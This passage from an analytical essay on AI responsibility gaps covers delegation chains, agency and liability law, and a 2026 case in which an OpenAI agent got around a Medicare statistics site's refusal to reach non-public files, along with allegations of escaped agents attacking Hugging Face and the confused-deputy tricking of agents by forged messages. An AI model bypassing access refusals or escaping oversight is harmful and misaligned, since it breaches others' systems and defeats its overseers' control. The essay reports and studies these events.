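I also doubt that responsibility should satisfy the second axiom. A buyer who knowingly exposes patients to a 5% risk to save a little money can be wholly to blame for doing so. The 0.049 we calculated for such a choice measures how much it raised the risk, so it does not mean that 95% of the blame belongs to somebody else or to nobody.

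Completeness is reasonable for compensation, because the payments should cover the loss, but blame has no fixed total. If two officers turn their keys and either could have stopped the launch, neither can claim to be only half responsible. Tibebu and Shemtaga defend completeness by citing joint liability, but under that rule each defendant can owe the whole sum, which suggests that shares of responsibility need not add up to 1.

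The axioms together also have the strange implication that adding members to a loop can eliminate unassigned responsibility. At an autonomy of 0.8, a loop of three leaves 0.4 of the responsibility unassigned, but a loop of five can assign 0.2 to each member and leave none. The pharmacy could apparently solve its problem by routing the orders past two more employees, even though neither could foresee much.

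Tibebu and Shemtaga's proof also leaves out some important parties. They exclude outsiders from responsibility on the grounds that nobody outside the loop can affect the outcomes in question. But their model lets outsiders send information into the loop, which can change what happens there. A developer that updates the purchasing system every month is one example.

The experiments do not resolve any of this. Tibebu and Shemtaga generated 3,000 random groups of people and systems and found unassigned responsibility only above the horizon. They calculated the unassigned part with the theorem's formula, so the results had to agree with the theorem. They acknowledge that the experiments test only the model's internal consistency, and that nobody has yet estimated the autonomy scores of systems in real use.

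They suggest the Shapley value as one way to assign responsibility above the horizon. This would work because the shares are defined to add up to the total, but it drops the limit on foresight. They also argue that effects fail to add up in loops, since each party's influence depends on how the others respond. Effects can fail to add up outside loops too. In the worked example, the developer's and deployer's precautions removed 24 points together but nothing separately.

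### Carrying authority and intent down a chain

Before dividing blame, investigators have to find out who asked for what. An instruction may change each time somebody passes it on. If a manager requires that suppliers be certified, and each handover has an independent 95% chance of preserving that requirement, it has about an 86% chance of surviving three handovers and about a 60% chance of surviving ten. Tomašev and colleagues warn that agents following instructions uncritically will pass small misunderstandings down a chain.

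Ferreira uses "mandate" for the revocable authority that, in his view, makes a principal answerable for an agent. He distinguishes the principal from the delegator, who assigns a particular task, and from the owner, who keeps the agent running and can shut it down. The sourcing agent's delegator is the purchasing system, its ultimate principal is the pharmacy, and its owner may be a firm the manager has never heard of. If no mandate is in force, Ferreira holds the owner responsible.

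Suppose each handover leaves a record of the mandate, and the sourcing agent buys an uncertified drug. If the manager's instruction requires certification but the purchasing system's request to the sourcing agent does not, the purchasing system dropped the condition, and its developer should explain why. If both contain the condition, the sourcing agent exceeded its authority, and investigators should turn to its owner. If neither does, investigators still have to work out what the manager meant by "lowest cost".

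Tomašev and colleagues add that an agent should pass on only the permissions that the next agent needs. Unlike a record, this limits what the parties can do. If the pharmacy's account can pay only certified suppliers, no agent further down can use it to buy an uncertified drug, however badly it misinterprets the request. Whoever sets the account's limits can prevent such a purchase and knows how, so she meets the conditions for both counterfactual and epistemic responsibility.

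Permissions can enforce only what somebody has managed to specify. They also do not prevent what security engineers call the confused deputy problem, in which an outsider tricks an agent into misusing authority it properly holds. For example, a sourcing agent with permission to pay any certified supplier could still pay the wrong one because of a forged message.

A principal at the top of a chain often cannot watch the agents at the bottom. She may have no contract with their owners, and the firm in the middle may want to keep its suppliers secret. Tomašev and colleagues therefore propose that each agent check the one below it and send a signed report to the one above. The principal then monitors how well the agents in the middle check those below them, perhaps with the help of an outside certifier. Their sample report records a task as complete, with a quality score of 0.87 and the computing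 time used. Such a report on the pharmacy's order would not show whether the supplier was certified. Their proposal to delegate a task only if someone can verify the result would help more. The sourcing agent's task could then count as complete only when the agent supplied a valid certificate.

| Record or control | What investigators could establish | What would remain open |
|---|---|---|
| The mandate at each handover | Who authorised the work, and where a condition was lost | What the principal meant by a vague instruction |
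| Permissions that narrow at each step | Which purchases each agent could make, and who could have blocked them | Whether the principal wanted a purchase that the permissions allowed |
| Signed reports | What each agent reported, and who could have read it | Whether the report was true |
| Logs of each agent's work | What information it had when it acted | Why it acted, since its stated reasoning may not match what happened inside it |

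The most important record may depend on the accusation. Gabison and Xian explain that under American law a principal who chooses an agent carelessly may be liable for negligent selection. If that agent then chooses other agents, they think the principal's fault is more likely to be negligent supervision. To assess negligent selection, investigators need to know what the manager's company found out before it bought the purchasing system. To assess negligent supervision, they need to know what the company checked afterwards, and whether anyone there knew that the system was using other agents.

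Ferreira's account is purely theoretical, and Tomašev and colleagues offer their framework as a guide for protocols that others would have to develop. Even if the records worked perfectly, an investigator might follow them from one learned system to another without reaching a person. Ferreira would require every agent to have an identifiable owner who can shut it down. The patients' families would then at least have someone to question, but the owner of the sourcing agent may never have heard of the pharmacy and could hardly have intervened in a purchase that took two seconds.

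## Assigning responsibility by rule when no one meets the conditions

Suppose the investigators finish tracing the pharmacy's order and find nobody at fault. The manager gave a careful instruction, the developer ran reasonable checks, and the owner of the sourcing agent had never heard of the pharmacy. The patients still fell ill, and their families want compensation and someone to answer to them. Philosophers disagree about whether any responsibility is missing in such a case, but in the meantime courts have to decide who pays.

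### Whether anything is missing

Tigard (2021) argues in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* that we have several ways of holding someone responsible, and that losing one leaves the rest. The families can still ask the manager why she used the system and the developer how it works. Tigard thinks we can even direct some of these practices at the system, for instance by correcting it. This is the weakest part of his case, because retraining a purchasing system looks more like repair than blame, and a mechanic who repairs faulty brakes is not holding the car responsible.

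Königs (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Responsibility Gaps*, asks people who believe in gaps to say when they occur and why they would be bad. Under Himmelreich's substitution test, there is a gap if a person in the system's place would have been to blame. A common objection to gaps is that people become careless when nobody can blame them. Königs thinks this worry is overstated, though Bartling and Fischbacher's experiment gives it some support, since far more of their players delegated when doing so could spare them a punishment. But a legislature can make people pay for harm even if they do not deserve blame for it, so the remedy for carelessness may be a liability rule rather than finding someone to blame.

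In *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Santoni de Sio and Mecacci argue that there are four kinds of gap, with different causes:

- **Culpability:** nobody deserves blame or punishment for the harm.
- **Moral accountability:** people cannot explain their own decisions to others because they do not understand the system they relied on.
- **Public accountability:** citizens cannot get an explanation from a public body, such as a state hospital that cannot say how it chose a supplier.
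- **Active responsibility:** the people who build and use a system do not know their duties, or lack the means or the motive to carry them out.

A manager who releases orders without seeing the supplier cannot explain her purchases, even if every batch is clean. A screen that showed the supplier would let her explain them, but there might still be nobody to blame for the next contaminated batch.

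Santoni de Sio and Mecacci's remedy is "meaningful human control". The system must respond to the relevant human reasons, and at least one person involved in its design or use must understand both what it can do and her own responsibility for it. Deciding whose reasons are relevant is difficult, because the manager and the patients may disagree about how much risk a saving is worth. Of the four gaps, Matthias described only the culpability gap. Any badly run office can have the other three, but it still has reason to fix them.

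Danaher (2022) argues in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* that some responsibility gaps are welcome. Suppose the pharmacy has one dose left and two patients need it equally. Whoever chooses will fail one of them, and may feel guilty for years about a choice that had no right answer. Danaher thinks it can be better to leave such a choice to a machine, which spares the person this burden without passing it to somebody else.

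However, somebody has to decide how the machine will choose. If the manager tells it to favour younger patients, she has already made the tragic choice herself, and she is still responsible, as the dean was after passing a proposal to her committee. If she has no view about who should get the dose, drawing lots would spare her the choice just as well as the machine would. People also have a motive to describe ordinary choices as tragic. A manager who did not want to answer for buying a cheaper drug with a 5% contamination rate could call it a painful trade-off, even though it is not a tragic choice.

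### Answering without being at fault

In *Can We Bridge AI's Responsibility Gap at Will?* (2022), Kiener assumes that responsibility gaps exist and asks whether a person could close one by volunteering to take responsibility. He argues that, just as a promise creates a new duty, a person can make herself answerable for harm an AI system has caused, even after it has happened. He rejects Champagne and Tonkens's stronger proposal, in which a military commander accepts blame and punishment in advance for whatever an autonomous weapon does, because agreeing to take the blame does not make someone deserve it. A manager who makes herself answerable commits to giving the families of those harmed an explanation and a serious response, which she can actually do. In *Strict Moral Answerability* (2024), Kiener argues that people can sometimes owe an answer for harm without having been at fault.

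If answerability depended only on volunteering, the families would get nothing from a manager who stayed silent. Strict answerability avoids this problem, but her answer may still be empty because she may not know why the system broke her rule. The most she can do is find out, which requires records that the developer may hold.

Goetze (2022) argues in *Mind the Gap* that computing professionals should take responsibility for the harm their systems do, even when they are not to blame for it, because of their "moral entanglement" with the systems they design. Parents have the same kind of tie to a small child, and often apologise and pay for what the child has broken even if they were watching the child properly.

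This is harder to apply to a team than to a parent. Thousands of people may have contributed to the purchasing system, including the engineers who trained its underlying language model and volunteers who wrote open-source code years earlier. They cannot all be entangled to the same degree, and Goetze's analogy gives little guidance on how far the entanglement extends. It could also leave a junior engineer apologising for her employer's decision, which would put her in a moral crumple zone like the one Elish describes for operators.

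Neither proposal tells the families who will pay their medical bills.

### Authority in the law of agency

The law of agency determines when one party's acts bind another. Under the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), a summary of US common law, an agent has actual authority for an act if she reasonably believes, from what the principal has said or done, that the principal wants her to do it.

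This definition protects a human buyer who makes a sensible mistake. Suppose the pharmacy's past conduct gives him good reason to think that the manager accepts uncertified supply, but she privately objects. He still has actual authority, and the purchase binds the pharmacy. Similarly, the system in the earlier case acted on a well-founded 98% estimate, but its manager was the one in fifty who objected. She did not choose the purchase, but it would probably have bound her if a human agent had made it.

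The definition applies to a learned system only if the system has something that counts as a belief about what the principal wants, and if there is a standard for whether that belief is reasonable. An estimate such as p might count as a belief, though many systems have no such number that anyone could read off. For a human buyer, the standard includes what people in his trade know. A learned system's background assumptions come from its training, so in practice the developer has supplied much of the system's understanding of the principal, and the principal may never have seen those assumptions.

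The definition also belongs to a body of law in which the agent can be held liable. A human agent who exceeds her authority can owe compensation to the principal, and to an outsider who relied on her claim to be authorised. A purchasing system has no money and owes no duties, so one of the people involved with it has to bear the loss.

The Restatement avoids some of these problems because its commentary treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them, not as agents. But an instrument has no authority to exceed, so this leaves open how to treat a purchase the manager would never have approved. A court could ask what a reasonable human agent with the same instruction and information would have believed. A human buyer told to "keep the drug in stock at the lowest cost" would probably not have inferred that uncertified supply was acceptable, so by this standard the purchase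 was unauthorised.

The pharmacy might have to pay the supplier even so. Under the doctrine of apparent authority, an agent's act binds the principal if an outsider reasonably believes that the agent has authority and the principal's own conduct led to that belief. If the pharmacy had paid for the system's last fifty orders without complaint, the supplier could reasonably have assumed that it would pay for the next one. The patients' claim is separate, because they made no contract with the supplier and their injuries do not depend on what the supplier believed about the system's authority.

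### What each liability rule encourages

Under the doctrine of *respondeat superior*, an employer is vicariously liable for wrongs its employees commit at work, even if it chose and supervised them carefully. The rule is hard to apply to software because it requires the employee to have committed a wrong. A court could use a version of the substitution test and make the pharmacy pay whenever a human employee would have been at fault for the same act. Strict liability would make the pharmacy pay for all the harm its system caused, including harm that even a careful person would not have avoided.

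An invented example shows how the incentives differ. Suppose the purchasing system is expected to cause patients £10,000 of harm a year. Asking for confirmation before unusual orders costs the pharmacy £2,000 a year and reduces the harm to £4,000. Reading the system's logs carefully costs another £1,000 a year and reduces the harm further, to £1,500. A court can tell whether the pharmacy had a confirmation step, but not how carefully anyone read the logs. With or without these precautions, half the harm comes from orders for which a human buyer would have been at fault. The table gives the pharmacy's yearly cost, including expected damages.

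| Rule | No precautions | Confirmation | Confirmation and logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence | £6,000 | £2,000 | £3,000 |
| Liability as if for an employee | £5,000 | £4,000 | £3,750 |
| Strict liability | £10,000 | £6,000 | £4,500 |

Under negligence, a pharmacy without the confirmation step pays for the £6,000 of harm that the step would have prevented. Once it has the step, it pays no damages, so it has no financial reason to read the logs, as it would under the other two rules.

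The rules also affect whether the pharmacy uses the system at all. Suppose the system saves £4,000 a year compared with buying by hand, and buying by hand harms nobody. Both precautions together cost £3,000 and still leave £1,500 of harm, so the pharmacy and its patients together are £500 worse off than without the system. Under strict liability, the pharmacy will not use it. Under negligence, the pharmacy will use it and gain £2,000, while patients bear £4,000 of harm. If the pharmacy is liable as if for an employee, it will use the system and gain £250.

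Strict liability works this well only if victims discover the harm and the pharmacy can pay. If half the harm is never discovered, the strictly liable pharmacy's costs are the same as in the middle row of the table, and it will use the system after all. A developer with £50,000 in assets has little financial reason to care whether a claim is for £50,000 or £5 million. Compulsory insurance can help, because an insurer that would have to pay the larger claim has a reason to charge careless developers more.

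When several parties are liable for the same harm, the law also has to decide who bears the risk that one of them cannot pay. Suppose a patient has lost £100,000, and a court finds the developer 60% at fault and the pharmacy 40%. If each owes only its own share and the developer is bankrupt, the patient gets £40,000. Under joint and several liability, she can recover the full £100,000 from the pharmacy, which may then try to get £60,000 back from the developer. The pharmacy therefore has a reason to choose developers who are solvent and insured. But the richest party may have to pay for a fault it could hardly have influenced.

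### How recent laws allocate responsibility

A gap in liability is not always a reason to change the law. Huq's *When Autonomous AI Breaks the Law* attributes this view to the Law Commission of England and Wales, which advises on law reform. In one of the Commission's examples, an autonomous robot injures a child despite extensive safety precautions. The company that made or used the robot may not be negligent, even if it could have foreseen the injury, because it took all reasonable care. In another, an AI system makes false statements to investors without any employee knowing, and the company may escape criminal liability because nobody had the knowledge or recklessness that the offence requires. The Commission points out that the law has never required someone to be liable for every harm, and asks whether a particular gap is unacceptable given the purposes of civil and criminal liability.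 Its position resembles the view that some outcomes are just bad luck, but it leaves room for reform.

Contracts are the simplest case, because the parties can agree in advance on who is bound. The UNCITRAL *Model Law on Automated Contracting* (2024), a United Nations template that states can enact, attributes an automated system's action according to the procedure the parties have agreed on. If they have agreed on none, it attributes the action to the person who used the system for that purpose. Neither rule depends on what the system believed or whether it could have had authority.

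Under a separate provision of the model law, the other party cannot rely on an action if the user could not reasonably have expected it and the other party knew, or should have known, that the user did not expect it. Suppose the pharmacy's system orders a million boxes instead of a thousand. The order is still the pharmacy's, but a supplier who could see that it was a mistake cannot insist on payment. The supplier would have no reason to suspect an ordinary-looking order for an uncertified drug, so the pharmacy would have to pay for it.

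California's AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in lawsuits over harm that the system caused the harm autonomously. This rules out the simplest legal use of Matthias's argument, but it does not make the defendant liable. The defendant can still dispute causation, point to the fault of others, or argue that it could not have foreseen the harm. A developer could therefore still win by arguing that no reasonable developer would have expected the system to act as it did.

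The EU's revised Product Liability Directive makes manufacturers liable for harm from defective products without proof of fault, and it expressly covers software, including AI systems. Free open-source software not supplied commercially is exempt. The victim still has to show a defect, damage and a causal link, but a court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence. It can also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the victim shows that the defect or link is likely. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put the directive into national law, and it applies to products that reach the market after that date.

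The directive also limits the defence that a system changed after the manufacturer sold it. Courts must consider a product's ability to keep learning when they decide whether it is defective. A manufacturer cannot avoid liability by showing that the defect appeared after the sale if the defect came from software, updates or missing updates under its control. The programmer of Matthias's Mars vehicle argued that the vehicle had gathered its data after she handed it over. Under the directive, that argument alone would not protect a manufacturer who still controlled the software.

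Manufacturers can still argue that nobody could have discovered the defect, given the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, although member states may restrict this defence. It would suit the developer of a learned system whose human model failed in a way that no researcher had described.

The directive entitles individuals to compensation for death, injury, damage to property, and the loss of data that they do not use professionally. In the pharmacy case, a patient could claim against the maker of the contaminated drug and perhaps also against the developer of the purchasing system. A public agency could not claim under the directive if an AI agent broke into its website.

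### The Medicare portal

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent gained access to non-public files on a website that provides statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI had asked it to research public spending on medicine. According to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, the site refused the agent some information, and the agent found a way around the refusal. OpenAI said the information was aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and that it had found no evidence that the agent accessed patient records. The government described the direct harm as minor.

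| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 18 June (19 June in Australia) | The agent gains access to the files |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team documents the incident during a review of past runs |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs the website, at a public address for security tips |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the weakness and takes the website offline |
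| 19 September | The Prime Minister's office learns of the incident |
| 6 October | OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologises at a parliamentary inquiry |
| 10 November | The government announces plans for a regulator and new laws |

Most of this timeline comes from emails and messages that a minister tabled in parliament, which Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* sets out.

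OpenAI chose to run the agent on the open internet, and the agent lacked the usual safeguards of the company's public models. OpenAI could have prevented the access by keeping the agent offline, so it is counterfactually responsible. So is Services Australia, which could have taken its ageing website offline in May as easily as it did in September. Few people would blame the agency as much as the company whose agent got in. Kwon told the inquiry that Australian organisations should invest more in protecting their websites, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. That may be good advice, but a website's weak security does not entitle others to enter it.

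What OpenAI knew is less clear. The public record contains no sign that anyone there was aware of the access when it happened, and OpenAI says it found out in August. That does not settle whether it was epistemically responsible, since the company surely knew that an agent without internet access could not enter an Australian website. To judge how blameworthy OpenAI was, we would need to know how likely it should have thought such an incident was in June. Its later review covered billions of runs, and it has told more than 100 organisations about incidents involving its agents. If each run had only a one-in-ten-million chance of such an incident, we would expect 100 incidents in a billion runs. A company operating on that scale might well have predicted that an agent would enter some website, even though nobody could have predicted that it would be this one.

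California's lawsuit against OpenAI makes a similar argument about a more serious incident, the July attack by OpenAI's agents on the AI platform Hugging Face. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* (2026) calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI was testing models it knew to be dangerous in an environment with known kinds of weakness and too little oversight. It also alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs of escaped agents in the weeks before the attack. Some of those signs may have come before 18 June and some after, which matters a good deal for the Medicare case. No court has yet tested these allegations. An OpenAI spokesperson replies in NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified.

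Nobody has produced evidence that OpenAI wanted the files. Its spokesperson said the models "took actions we did not intend", which is plausible, since the company had little use for the internal file names of a foreign statistics website. The agent's reasons are harder to establish. It was apparently looking for answers to its research question, and non-public files might have contained them. In Ward and colleagues' sense, it may have intended to get the answers without intending to enter a restricted system. OpenAI could test this by rerunning the task with the same answers freely available, if it still has the model and the inputs.

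The public also does not know exactly what instructions OpenAI gave the agent. If they forbade bypassing access controls, the agent broke a stated limit. If they did not, OpenAI left out a constraint that most people would take for granted. The experiments described earlier found both kinds of failure, which need different remedies.

There may be a responsibility gap under the substitution test. A human researcher who went around the website's refusal would deserve some blame, even if her employer had supervised her carelessly. When a learned system does the same thing, only the employer is left to blame. If the employer was careless, it can still be blamed for that, so the gap is at most the share of blame the researcher would have borne.

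Responsibility for the delay is clear, because people at OpenAI knew about the access by 12 August and took another 29 days to tell the agency. Kwon explained that they had wanted to understand the facts first, but conceded that the company should have informed the people affected "much sooner". He also agreed that Services Australia might never have discovered the access without OpenAI's email. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026), he apologised and said the company "should have handled our responsibilities better". This is close to what Kiener means by taking answerability, although an apology for slow reporting does not explain why the agent went around the refusal.

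### What the Australian inquiries have found

A parliamentary committee on AI and a rapid review by government departments each examined these events. The committee wrote to the Prime Minister on 12 October. Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026) reports its early advice, which was to place independent experts inside leading AI companies and give security agencies early access to new models. Its final report followed with 46 recommendations, which do not change current law. According to Piper Alderman's *Australia’s AI Inquiry* (2026), a law firm's summary, they include deadlines for reporting incidents and evaluators with "employee-like access" to a laboratory's systems.

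The rapid review's *Terms of Reference*, which the Prime Minister's department (PM&C) issued in September, address liability more directly by including the question of whether existing offences, liabilities and penalties are enough to deter such incidents. The government has published and accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations but has not released the full report. The Prime Minister suggested that national security was the reason.

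Some of the reported facts have also changed since the first announcement. In September the deputy prime minister said the agent's contact with three other government websites appeared "entirely normal". Documents tabled in November indicate that it had first tried and failed to get non-public data from one of them, the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. By October OpenAI had confirmed that its agents had accessed data on at least five federal and state government websites, some of it non-public.

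It is still unclear whether anyone broke the law. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* states that the agent broke no current law, but it also reports that the federal police had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime. When reporters asked the Prime Minister whether OpenAI had avoided charges because it had not technically broken the law, he did not answer directly.

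One recommendation would make such a case easier to prosecute. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes a possible "failure to prevent" offence, which would apply when a company's AI model engages in harmful conduct that the company did not take reasonable steps to prevent. Prosecutors would not have to prove that anyone at the company knew what the model was doing, or that the model intended anything. The home affairs minister, Tony Burke, said nobody should be able to argue that they "didn't know the computer was loaded".

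The offence would depend on what counts as a reasonable step, so courts would have to weigh how much a precaution reduces the risk against the burden of taking it, as they would when judging the degree of blameworthiness. For the June access, one possible reasonable step is monitoring that lets staff stop a run when a model misuses the internet. OpenAI has since introduced this, which shows that it was feasible by October. To decide whether it was reasonable to expect in June, a court would need to know what OpenAI had already seen its agents do.

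Heavier penalties could also make companies slower to disclose what they find. OpenAI and Anthropic both told the committee that they would welcome a duty to report breaches by their agents, and acknowledged that reporting was at their discretion, according to Reuters' *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. The government plans to make reporting mandatory in legislation due in 2027. A company that discovers an incident nobody else has noticed would then have to choose between reporting itself and hoping that nobody finds out. The committee therefore recommends barring regulators from using certain compulsory reports to impose penalties, though they could still penalise the company based on an independent investigation. This would encourage companies to report, but regulators would need to find their own evidence before imposing penalties for an incident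 like the one in June, which the victim might never have noticed.
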